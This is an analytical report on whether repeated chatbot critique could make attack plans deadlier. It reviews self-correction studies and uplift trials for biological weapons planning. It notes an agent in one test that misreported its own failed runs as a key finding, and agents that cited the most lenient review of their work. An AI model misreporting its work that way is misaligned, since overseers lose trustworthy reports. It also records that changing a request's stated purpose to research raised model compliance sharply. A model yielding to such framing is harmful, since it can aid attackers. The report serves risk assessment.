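# Language models as critics of attack plans: evidence on repeated feedback, lethality and safe testing

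## What red teaming, uplift and lethality mean here

Red teaming is the practice of looking for faults in a plan, organisation or technology by acting as an opponent or critic. Armies, intelligence agencies and computer-security firms have long employed people to do it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now let anyone with a phone do a version of it. A user pastes in a plan, asks what is wrong with it, changes it and asks again. Students do this with essays and shopkeepers with business plans. Some terrorism researchers and AI developers worry that a person preparing an attack could do it too, and that more people would die as a result. Judging that worry requires careful definitions, because writers on the subject use several of the main terms in conflicting ways.

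### Two senses of red teaming

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, kept the colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to probe classified computer systems. After the attacks of September 2001 the Pentagon set up formal red teams to challenge the military's own assumptions.

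In its older sense, "red teaming" means criticising a plan. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) lists "stress-test a plan" as one use of the method, because planners tend to be over-optimistic and neglect the ways a plan can fail. The Ministry prefers a separate team of critics for hard problems. But such teams take time to assemble, and often there are not enough people to spare, so the handbook also teaches quick techniques that one person can use alone. It adds that Britain's adversaries red team as well. A chatbot can provide outside criticism of a plan without the time and people that a separate team needs, though the quality of that criticism is a separate question.

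Red teaming a model means probing an AI system to find out whether it gives harmful help. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, defines it as structured testing for "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system, which testers often carry out with the developer. Most people in the AI industry now mean this when they say "red teaming". One experiment can involve both kinds of red teaming, as when testers probe a model to learn whether it will critique an attacker's plan.

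A critique loop is a cycle in which someone criticises a plan, the planner revises it and the critic reviews it again. Majumdar and colleagues compare good red teaming to writing a research paper, which goes through rounds of corrections and redrafting. The whole loop can happen on paper. Outcome feedback is information from what happened when somebody tried the plan. If a friend reads a bread recipe and says it has too much salt, that is critique, while the taste of the loaf is outcome feedback. A chatbot can give unlimited critique, but it can pass on outcome feedback only if someone has tried the plan.

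### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is the improvement a model brings over what the same person could do with other public tools. A chatbot may give an alarming answer and still provide no uplift, if a search engine would have turned up the same information about as quickly. In a 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, the organisation Tech Against Terrorism adds that a confident but wrong answer gives no uplift either.

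Organizations use "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI as uplift, while the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) associates uplift studies with harmful tasks by bad actors. OpenAI, when it has used the term, has meant the difference between one version of a model and the next. The paper also notes that "uplift" suggests improvement, though a trial can find no effect or a negative one. A negative effect is possible when a model critiques plans, because bad advice can make a decent plan worse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an uplift study as a comparison between people working with an AI system and people working from a relevant baseline, such as the internet without AI.

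*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of uplift in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) fields. Generative uplift arises when a model helps write a plan from scratch, and revisionist uplift when it helps improve an existing plan. In their study, which Amazon ran with the firm Nemesys Insights, the two moved in opposite directions in at least one field. Any uplift from a critique loop is revisionist, so a test that only asks people to write plans from scratch can miss it.

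In an invented example, judges mark plans for a school fair out of 100. People who spend an evening with a search engine average 50, and people who spend it with a model average 60, so generative uplift is 10 points. People whose drafts scored 50 then get a second evening to revise them. The drafts reach 56 with the search engine and 63 with the model. Revisionist uplift is 7 points rather than the full 13 gained with the model, because six of those points came from returning to the plan after a break.

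The baseline for uplift is harder to define for criticism than for facts. A search engine can find facts, but it can't criticize a draft, so a model's criticism should also be compared with what the person could get elsewhere, such as from a friend or an online forum. Someone planning violence may have nobody they dare to ask, in which case even a mediocre critic could give them some uplift, though it would give none to a student with a good tutor.

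### What a model can do and what it will do

A model's ability is what it could do if it tried, and its willingness is what it agrees to do for a given user. "Willingness" here refers only to behaviour, not to whether a model wants things. In the Combating Terrorism Center article, Tech Against Terrorism treats ability as the limit on how dangerous a model can be, and willingness as what determines how much of that danger reaches a user. An attacker gets nothing from an able model that always refuses, and very little from a willing model that cannot tell a good plan from a bad one.

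Developers try to limit willingness with safeguards, which are measures meant to stop harmful use. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, use filters to check its inputs and outputs, monitor users' activity for signs of misuse, and set account rules that let them block a customer's access.

All of these safeguards can operate on a closed model, which people reach only through a service that its developer controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes it as files that anyone with enough computing power can run. The published model keeps its training, though people who have the files can alter it. The other safeguards exist only if whoever runs the model adds them, and the developer cannot recall a copy. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several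 months, and they allow kinds of misuse that nobody can monitor. So even if a closed model refuses a request today, an attacker may be able to get help from an open-weight model next year.

Tests of willingness judge either one answer to one question (single-turn) or a whole conversation (multi-turn). A critique loop needs at least two exchanges, so a single-turn test can show whether a model will start one but not what happens in later exchanges.

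A careless test of a dangerous ability can produce a lot of operational content, which is detail that would help someone carry out an attack. One way to avoid this is to use a substitute task, which is harmless but has the same structure as the dangerous one. Planning the school fair would work for some purposes, because it has a budget, a deadline, steps that depend on one another and plenty that can go wrong.

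### Four quantities inside lethality

People who say that AI could make terrorism "more lethal" may have any of four quantities in mind: how many attacks people attempt, how many go ahead, how many succeed as intended, and how much harm follows when they do. If unsuccessful attacks kill nobody, the quantities multiply:

deaths = attempts × share that go ahead × share of those that succeed × deaths per success

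An attack that goes wrong can still kill people, so a full account would add a term for those deaths and sum injuries separately.

"Attempts" here includes plots that never became attacks. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), from START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, uses separate terms for how far plots got and why they stopped. It calls a plot "completed" if the plotters carried it through to the last step, and "successful" if the physical act they planned took place, whatever the death toll. A plot "failed" if something the plotters did stopped it, such as a mechanical mistake or a change of heart, and was "foiled" if outsiders intervened. More than one label can apply to the same plot. Of 121 plots between 1993 and 2017, 15 succeeded completely and another ten partly, while police, informants or members of the public wholly or partly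 foiled 82%.

Counting only the attacks that happened therefore misses most of the activity. Hegghammer and Ketchley (2023), in *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, call the loss of plots before they become attacks "plot attrition". Using data on jihadism in Europe, they found that common research designs can give different answers depending on whether they count plots or attacks, and that adjusting for the strength of a state's security services does not fix the problem.

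Recent figures show that attempted attacks, completed attacks and casualties need not rise and fall together. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2025* (2025) lists 58 attacks for 2024, of which 34 were completed, five failed and 19 were foiled. The 2026 edition lists 45 for 2025, of which 22 were completed, three failed and 20 were foiled. Total attempts fell by 22% and completed attacks by 35%, while the number of foiled plots hardly changed. Jihadist attempts stayed at 24, but the number completed rose from six to nine. According to eucrim, a European criminal-law journal, jihadist attacks killed five people and injured 18 in 2024. In 2025 they killed five and injured 81. Injuries therefore more than quadrupled while attempts and deaths stayed level, although a single attack can make the difference with numbers this small, so the figures are little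 evidence of a trend.

Deaths per attack can also rise as total deaths fall. Researchers often call this ratio "lethality", though it covers only part of the sum above. According to figures on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, deaths from terrorism in Burkina Faso fell by 45% in 2025, while deaths per attack rose. The world average for deaths per attack fell from 2.1 to 1.8. In the same year, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026), total deaths fell by 28% worldwide but rose by 280% in the West, to 57.

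The share of plots that go ahead depends heavily on who is plotting. The same institute's *Global Terrorism Index 2026 Briefing* (2026) reports that 97% of plots involving a minor were foiled from 2022 to 2025, compared with 68% of plots by adults alone. At those rates, about three of every hundred additional plots involving a minor would go ahead, and about 32 of every hundred by adults alone.

### The argument in five premises

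The case for thinking that chatbot criticism could make attacks deadlier needs five things to be true.

1. Repeated critique improves plans.
2. This holds for attack plans.
3. Models give such help to people with violent aims.
4. Better plans cause more deaths.
5. A higher risk of getting caught does not cancel the gain.

Researchers can test premise 1 on essays, budgets and plans for school fairs. Premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1, because a critic that is useful on familiar subjects may be poor on rare and secret ones. Premise 3 is about willingness, and it can be true for some models and not others.

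The measure changes from expert ratings in premise 2 to deaths in premise 4. Researchers can ask experts to rate an attack plan, but they must not carry it out to check the rating. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own study, where experts judged the chances of success by reading the plans. Premise 4 therefore needs evidence from studies of real attacks that plans with higher ratings tend to cause more deaths.

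Another set of invented numbers illustrates premise 5. Suppose 30 of 100 plots go ahead, half of those succeed, and each success kills two people, for a total of 30 deaths. If critique raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, deaths rise to 36. But if the plotters' chats also expose some of them, so that only 25 plots go ahead, there are 15 successes and 30 deaths, the same toll as without critique even though the plans are better.

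None of the five premises concerns the number of attempts, which critique could raise or lower. Tech Against Terrorism suggests in the Combating Terrorism Center article that a model can encourage someone merely by seeming to take the project seriously. An honest list of faults might instead persuade the person that the plan is hopeless. Either effect could matter more than a change in the plan's quality.

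### Three hard cases

A novelist who pastes in a chapter and asks whether the villain's plot would work is asking the model to red team a plan, because the term describes an activity regardless of motive. The request does not count towards premise 3, because the novelist has no violent aims. But the model has only the text to go on, and an attacker can claim to be a novelist. In Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, changing only the stated reason for a request, from an openly harmful one to research, raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Operational content is a better dividing line here than motive. A critic can make a thriller more convincing by pointing out that the villain's accomplice has no reason to stay loyal, or that the police seem implausibly slow, without making a real attack more workable.

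A stadium's security team has a protective purpose but may need detail that a novelist can do without. Its members play the attacker, in what the UK Ministry of Defence calls a red cell, to improve their own defence. The help they get from a model is uplift in the ordinary sense of the word, and it should lower the share of attacks that succeed. But a list of gaps in a defence is also useful to an attacker, so operational content cannot be the only test. Much depends on who is asking and who else will see the answer. The company behind a closed model can at least try to check who its customers are, but nobody can do that for a model running on a private computer.

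The last case is a user whose aims emerge slowly. They begin with a budget and a timetable, spend some days complaining about people who have wronged them, and only later make it clear that the timetable is for an attack. The early answers may have improved the plan, and so provided uplift, but they are not evidence that the model was willing to help an attacker, because nothing had yet shown that the user was one. The answers that count for premise 3 are those given after the conversation as a whole has made the purpose clear, even if the latest message looks innocent by itself. Reasonable judges will disagree about where that point falls, but a tester who marks each reply separately will miss it.

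## How repeated critique changes a plan

Evidence that repeated critique from a language model improves a plan is mixed. Several studies in 2023 and 2024 found that models made their own answers worse by reviewing them. Newer models do better, but how much a plan improves still depends on the task, what the critic knows and who revises the plan.

### A charity run, drafted and redrafted

Suppose a volunteer is planning a five-kilometre charity run for 300 people. She pastes her draft plan into a chatbot, which points out that the run starts at 8:00 although the first bus listed in her notes is at 8:20, and that the budget leaves out insurance. She adds the insurance and moves the start to 10:00. Now the runners will arrive at the same time as the crowd for a football match on the next pitch, and the two events share a car park. The chatbot may catch the clash in the next round, but only if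 she has mentioned the match.

The draft has to be specific enough for a critic to find errors in it. A critic can check whether 200 cups are enough for 300 runners, but not whether "arrange water" is adequate. The draft also has to state the aim, because a £25 entry fee may be sensible for raising money but a mistake for attracting beginners.

A useful critique finds real faults, says where each one is, and leaves the sound parts alone. *AhaPro* (2026), a paper on how models solve rebus puzzles, cites earlier work by Tyen and colleagues in which models corrected their reasoning better when told where the error was. Whoever revises the plan then has to fix the fault and notice how the fix affects the rest of the plan. Deciding when to stop requires judging whether the new draft is better than the old one.

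### Counting faults

A simple equation combines these steps. Let F be the number of faults in the plan, p the share of them that one round removes, and q the number of new faults that the round adds:

F(next) = F(1 − p) + q

Suppose the volunteer's draft has 20 faults, with p = 0.3 and q = 1. The first round removes six faults and adds one, leaving 15. The next two rounds bring the count to 11.5 and then 9.05, which can be read as averages over many such plans. The count levels off at F = q/p, or about 3.3, where each round adds as many faults as it removes. Each round closes 30% of the remaining gap to that level, so the first three rounds produce about two-thirds of the total possible improvement.

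With a worse critic, for which p = 0.1 and q = 3, the number of faults rises from 20 to 21, then to 21.9, and gradually approaches 30. Even under the original rates, a plan that starts with only two faults has 2.4 after one round, because the critic removes 0.6 faults on average and adds one. That critic improves plans with more than 3.3 faults and worsens those with fewer. The volunteer can avoid the harm by keeping the older draft whenever the new one is worse, provided she can tell which is better.

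The equation counts every fault equally, though forgetting first aid matters more than ordering too few safety pins. It also assumes that the critic can see every fault. Suppose five of the 20 depend on local facts missing from the plan, such as a gate that the park keeper locks on Sundays. If the critic can never find those five but can see all the new faults, the count falls from 20 to 16.5, then to 14.05, and eventually levels off near 8.3. Both p and q will vary between models and subjects, so testers have to estimate them for each case by counting faults before and after a round.

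### The first experiments

*Self-Refine* (2023), by Madaan and colleagues, describes a version of the loop that later researchers often start from. One model receives three instructions in turn: write a draft, give feedback on it, and rewrite it using the feedback. The model repeats the last two steps until the draft meets a stopping condition, and it needs no extra training. In one of the paper's examples, a model replies blandly to someone who wants to play table tennis, criticizes its reply for containing no information about the game, and then writes a more engaging one.

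The gains varied by task. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reprints the original results, which show large improvements in writing dialogue, inventing acronyms and rewriting text to reverse its sentiment. Maths scores barely changed, with GPT-3.5 staying at 64.1% and GPT-4 rising from 92.9% to 93.1%.

Reflexion, a method that Shinn and colleagues published the same year, had a model write a critique of each failed attempt and then try again. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) points out that such methods rely on "oracle signals", such as a label that marks an answer right or wrong. The model therefore did not have to detect its own failures.

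Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested self-correction without labels showing which answers were right. GPT-4 correctly answered 95.5% of a sample of 200 school maths problems at the first attempt. They then told it to review its work and answer again, and accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. When they instead used the correct answers to stop the loop as soon as the model was right, accuracy rose to 97.5%. Using the labels this way prevented GPT-4 from revising right answers. Without them, revision could introduce many more errors than it could fix, because only 4.5% of the first answers were wrong.

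Weaker models lost far more accuracy when they critiqued their own answers. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Huang and colleagues think this is because the wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to look for problems makes it more likely to switch to another option. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, but its changes made right answers wrong more often than they corrected wrong ones.

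Two results in the same paper show that a critique loop can look effective when the benefit came from a clearer request or from more attempts. On one writing task, the Self-Refine team had reported a rise from 44 to 67 after several rounds, but their feedback instructions described the task more fully than the original request had. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller description into the first request, first drafts scored 81.8, and critique then lowered the score to 75.1. They also tested a debate in which copies of a model criticised one another's answers to maths problems. With nine answers in total, the debate reached 83.0%, while a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

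### Puzzles that involve planning

The puzzles in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) are closer to planning an event than school maths is. GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds on each puzzle, and a computer program can tell with certainty whether an answer is right. The Game of 24 involves combining four numbers to make 24. Graph colouring involves colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. Blocksworld asks for a sequence of moves that rearranges some blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the familiar words disguised. The table gives the share of 100 puzzles of each kind that GPT-4 solved.

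| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 criticises itself | A program names the first error | 25 separate attempts, checked by a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 14% |

Self-critique lowered the score on three of the four puzzles. The graph colouring score collapsed because GPT-4 rejected correct answers and then ran out of rounds on worse ones. In a separate test of its checking, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings.

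In the last column, GPT-4 received no critique. It answered the same question repeatedly, and the program accepted any correct answer. In three puzzles, this worked better than telling the model what it had got wrong. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from having enough guesses and a reliable checker, and that the model is mainly useful as an "idea generator".

Blocksworld fits that conclusion less well. GPT-4 solved 87% of instances when a program named the first faulty step, 60% when the program reported only that the plan was wrong, and 72% when given 25 separate attempts, so the content of the criticism seems to have mattered. Blocksworld also resembles an ordinary plan more than the Game of 24 or graph colouring does, since each step depends on the ones before, and it is the only puzzle in which GPT-4's own critique helped. A hundred instances of one puzzle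 is limited evidence, but it is a reason not to dismiss the critique of plans because of the other results. However, self-critique took GPT-4 from 4% to zero on Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same structure with unfamiliar names, so whatever made the critique useful depended on familiar language.

### What has changed since GPT-4

These experiments used models that are about three years old. Many current models are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and often correct themselves as they go. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the working of several open-weight models and let them continue. The models often recovered within the same answer, sometimes by acknowledging the mistake and sometimes by working around it without mentioning it. Even models without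 special training in long reasoning did this, which suggests that the earlier experiments understated models' ability to correct themselves. Developers have since found ways to strengthen this ability, and *AhaPro* mentions one called SCoRe, a 2025 method that uses multi-turn reinforcement learning to train a model to correct itself.

Reasoning models now in effect do part of the critique loop themselves. A reasoning model has probably done some checking before the user sees its first answer, so that answer should contain fewer faults for a second round of the same kind of checking to find.

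More checking does not always help, though. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) studied small models, including reasoning models, and found that accuracy was lower when self-corrections were longer. The length may not be the cause, since harder problems may also lead to longer answers. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that improve models through written feedback, reports that self-correction gets worse when the critic tends to miss the same errors that the writer makes, especially in smaller models. A separately trained critic does better. But if the error comes from a fact the model lacks, neither reviewing its own work nor better reasoning alone will supply that fact.

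### Checkable and open-ended tasks

With a reliable checker, the writer can discard any revision that fails, so mistakes waste time but do not accumulate. In the experiments by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4's score never fell from one round to the next when a program did the checking. On the charity run, a spreadsheet can show whether the budget adds up and a map can show whether the route is five kilometres long. No comparable test exists for whether beginners will enjoy the route, so the volunteer has to rely on somebody's judgement. If that judgement is poor, she may replace a good route with a worse one without noticing.

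Self-Refine's results seem to point the other way, because its gains came on dialogue and acronyms, with hardly any on maths. But in the maths result, the model had no outside check and could not reliably tell which answers were wrong. Dialogue has no right answers for a revision to spoil. The large gains on open-ended tasks may be real, but they are gains in ratings, and a reply that adds a few facts and sounds friendlier will usually please a judge whether or not it is better for the person who receives it. Stechly and colleagues similarly complain that researchers often have another model score tasks that lack a firm standard of correctness, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

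Recent tests on office work show the same divide between clear and open-ended tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that staff do at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, and marked the results by the group's standard for its employees. In October the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgement. Epoch dropped one basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try.

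A mistake by GPT-6 Astra in the same test shows how a loop can go wrong when no one is checking. While running a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Feedback that only polished the write-up would have made this false result more convincing, but a critic who asked whether the set-up was sound would have caught the error.

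Newer models still had trouble in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. A model that stays with its first attempt may never use its ability to revise, and one that overrates its own work is a bad judge of which draft to keep. A person can overcome the first problem by insisting on another round, but the second is harder to get around unless that person can spot the better version.

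### Flattery and invented facts

A flattering critic lowers p because it leaves faults in place, and it also encourages the planner to stop too soon. Invented facts raise q. Suppose the chatbot falsely tells the volunteer that the council requires a special permit for runs with more than 200 people. She caps entries at 199 and loses a third of her income because of a fault that her first draft did not have.

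GPT-4's critiques contained many inventions of this sort. Stechly and colleagues found that when it reviewed graph colourings, it complained about links that did not exist, misreported the colours of points, and often missed the rule that the colouring broke. In the block puzzles, it made false claims about whether a move was possible. Those puzzles state every relevant fact in the prompt, so GPT-4 was making mistakes about information it had been given. A critic of a real event has to fill in far more from memory.

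Leniency is harder to measure. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had several models rank answers to medical questions, then compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with a panel of other judges' ranking of the same answer. Holding the answer fixed separates favouritism from quality. Judges ranked their own answers higher than the panel did, even when authorship was hidden. The Qwen model did so although its answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Removing the scoring guide did not weaken the effect, and revealing authorship reduced it slightly. That last result suggests that judges favour their own answers because of the style or content, not simply because the answers carry their name.

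The bias varies. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used models to judge which of two pieces of feedback on a story was better. Compared with the other judges, Gemma and LLaMA gave their own model families win rates about 4% and 3% higher, while Qwen gave its own family a win rate about 3% lower. Differences this small would hardly matter to a writer.

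A research trial covered by the trade magazine R&D World shows that AI critique can be lenient over many rounds of revision. AI agents tried to answer open-ended research questions and had review tools to criticise their drafts. Over ten rounds of revision on one paper, an agent's review of its own work never recommended acceptance, but it mostly returned a "weak reject" where human experts rejected the work outright. When the review tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one and cited it in their final reports. The tools also found some of the problems that the human experts later raised, but the agents largely failed to fix them.

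The situation is slightly different when a person writes the draft and a chatbot critiques it, because the model's bias towards its own writing would then work against the user's text. The model might rate its suggested rewrite above a better original, and a planner who trusts that rating would lose the better version.

### What happens when someone tries the plan

Unlike opinion, outcome feedback does not depend on what the critic knows. If 30 volunteers jog the route on a Sunday, they will reach the locked gate whether or not anybody thought to ask about it. The run exposes the five faults that written critique could never find, which kept the count at 8.3.

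Feedback from outcomes also has drawbacks. It is slower, since a rehearsal takes a morning and another round with a chatbot takes a minute. The volunteer can't learn how the plan works in rain from one dry Sunday. An outcome also doesn't always reveal why something went wrong. If only 120 people sign up, the cause might be the fee, the date or the posters. Opinion is quick to get and comes with reasons, but it may be false. Opinion and outcomes work best together, which is part of why an armed group that reviews its past attacks is in a different position from a person with only a written plan.

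Until this autumn models seemed bad at learning from outcomes. In July Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that models' scores did not improve when they played *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure and complicated card-based game, up to 30 times in a row. The models could take notes, and only the last fifth of the games counted. They hardly experimented with different sets of cards, the choice that mattered most, and they kept making the same tactical errors. A strategy guide by an experienced player gained them only two to three and a half extra objectives out of 21, though Epoch later found that a guide with more specific steps helped more.

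That result no longer holds for newer models. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first to improve substantially over ten games. Claims that models cannot learn from some kind of feedback have quickly become outdated, so the failures from 2023 may not apply to newer models either.

A game gives a clear score within hours, while feedback in research is often slower or less clear. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could discover a new training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The agents got plenty of outcome feedback from real experiments, using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best efforts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. The experiments showed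 how well an idea worked, but the agents still had to think of better ideas to test.

### Advice to small businesses in Kenya

In almost all of these studies, a model revises its own work and a program or a panel scores the result. In practice, a person reads the criticism and decides what to do about it, and what matters is how the plan turns out. A field experiment in Kenya comes closer to these conditions. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023) studied 640 small-business owners over five months. They randomly chose which owners got access to an assistant built on GPT-4, then compared the two groups' revenues and profits.

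*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* detected no average effect of an AI assistant on business performance. It reports that owners whose businesses were already weak did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those with strong businesses may have done over 15% better. The evidence for the gain among strong businesses is less firm than the evidence that the two groups fared differently.

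In the published paper, the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, so the difference appears to lie in which suggestions they acted on. In an earlier draft, Otis and colleagues attributed the difference to the weaker owners seeking help with harder problems. Because the explanation changed, the cause is less certain than the difference itself.

The fault equation alone would have predicted the opposite, because a plan with many faults has the most to gain from a given critic. The prediction fails if p and q depend on the user as well as the model. Given seven sound suggestions and three bad ones, a good manager may act only on the sound ones, while someone with less judgement may pick two of the bad ones because they are easier or more exciting. The assistant ran on GPT-4, and a newer model would presumably offer fewer bad suggestions, which should help the weaker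 group most. But users would still choose which suggestions to follow, and those whose poor judgement led to a faulty first draft would use the same judgement to choose.

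## Experiments on whether a model improves an attack plan

Premise 2 is about attack plans, whereas experiments on puzzles, office work and small businesses can only show whether critique improves plans in general. Since 2023 researchers have tested the premise by asking people to write hypothetical attack plans, giving some of them a language model, and having experts mark the results. Models from 2023 and early 2024 made no detectable difference. Some later models helped, most clearly in biological planning with safeguards removed, although the plans still contained errors that would have made them fail. Hardly any of these studies cover revising a plan rather than writing one.

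Nearly all the experiments concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which attackers rarely use. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) counts 36 biological attacks among the 209,706 that the Global Terrorism Database records over 50 years. Results from these experiments may not apply to simpler attacks, which have fewer steps that need expert knowledge and so may leave a critic less to correct.

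### RAND's 15 teams

The same RAND report, published in January 2024, describes an experiment with models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack. Four teams were randomly assigned the internet alone, four the internet and a model the report calls LLM A, and four the internet and another model, LLM B. Each person could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Three extra teams with unusual mixes of skills also had a model.

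Experts in biology and in security marked each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues then combined the mark for biological feasibility, B, with the mark for operational feasibility, O:

viability = √(B × O)

This score is lower than the ordinary average whenever the two marks differ. Marks of 4 and 9 give 6.0 rather than 6.5, so strength in one half of a plan does not fully make up for weakness in the other.

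Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a model averaged 3.30. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. LLM A's teams scored 0.12 points above the internet teams and LLM B's scored 0.56 below, but neither difference was significant either. No plan scored high enough to be labelled satisfactory.

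The experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from using a model. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. By RAND's estimate, the experiment could detect a change of about one point, and confirming a difference as small as 0.22 would have taken ten times as many teams.

Refusals also make the result harder to interpret. LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, and its users went back to search engines. LLM B refused less often, but its users lost time checking its answers. Because RAND tested only models with safeguards in place, the experiment can't distinguish a lack of ability from a refusal to answer.

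The people on a team seem to have mattered more than the model. Two of the extra teams had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they got the lowest and third-lowest scores of all 15 teams. The third extra team was highly skilled with language models and had no background in biology or operations, but it got the highest score. The chat logs and interviews suggested that this team did well by reading published research carefully rather than through help from the model. Experts also did not formally discuss its plan, a step that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The test that gave the p-value of 0.64 excluded all three extra teams.

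Users were poor judges of how much the model had helped. One team with LLM B told the researchers that it had got the information it needed, but its plan scored lowest of the main 12.

Other trials from that period also found little uplift. In an exercise described in Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models, pairs of people planned fictional chemical or biological attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and Llama 3. The paper reports no significant uplift. Gupta and colleagues list two more trials from 2024. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most mild uplift, which was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. Anthropic tested Claude 3 with 30 experts and found no significant uplift.

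### Anthropic's trials with safeguards removed

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new Claude model, describing what the model can do and how the company tested it. Its planning trials compare people who have Claude with people who have only the internet, which Anthropic regards as the most accessible alternative. The trials use versions of Claude without safeguards, so they come closer than RAND's experiment to measuring the model's ability alone.

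In the trial for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the drafts against a detailed list of key steps. People with only the internet averaged 25%, those with Sonnet 4 42%, and those with Opus 4 63%. Anthropic reports these gains as uplift of 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. The earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 had provided an uplift of 1.53× on the same marking scheme.

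Ratios like these depend heavily on the baseline. Opus 4 added 38 percentage points, and if the internet group had scored 50% instead of 25%, the same gain would have been only 1.76×. Anthropic's risk analysis treated uplift of up to 2.8× as acceptable and uplift of 5× or more as a significant additional risk. But with the internet group at 25%, a perfect score would have been only 4×, so no model could have reached the upper threshold by that measure. Anthropic also gave an alternative threshold of 0.8 for what it calls raw uplift. Opus 4 was slightly below the lower threshold of 2.8×. Anthropic decided that this was too close to the threshold and released the model with stronger protections.

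All the participants, including those with Opus 4, made critical errors. The marking scheme gives credit for each correct step, so a plan can score well and still fail because it leaves out one essential step. The rise from 25% to 63% is therefore good evidence that Opus 4 helped people write more complete and accurate plans, but much weaker evidence that any of the plans would have worked.

A later trial, reported in the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), counted critical errors directly. Biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a difficult laboratory procedure that is relevant to biological weapons but already published. Graders checked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic reports that the 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the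 ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its hours over four days and the others over three, which may be why Opus 4.5 appears to have done better than Opus 4.6.

People using Mythos Preview did significantly better than people with only the internet, though only six people were in the internet-only group. The best procedure anyone wrote with Mythos Preview still had two critical failures. In five more runs, Claude worked alone with extra software tools and averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the people using it.

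Counts of critical failures help to explain why a plan can score better without becoming more dangerous, at least at first. If any one critical failure is fatal to a plan, going from six failures to one leaves its chance of success at zero, and only removing the last one can raise it. Someone who repeatedly criticises and revises a plan could therefore improve its score for many rounds without improving its chance of success, then reach a working plan in a single round. Average scores can't show how near anyone is to that point, so the number of plans with no critical failures, which was zero in this trial, is worth tracking separately.

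### Whether Claude challenges a bad plan

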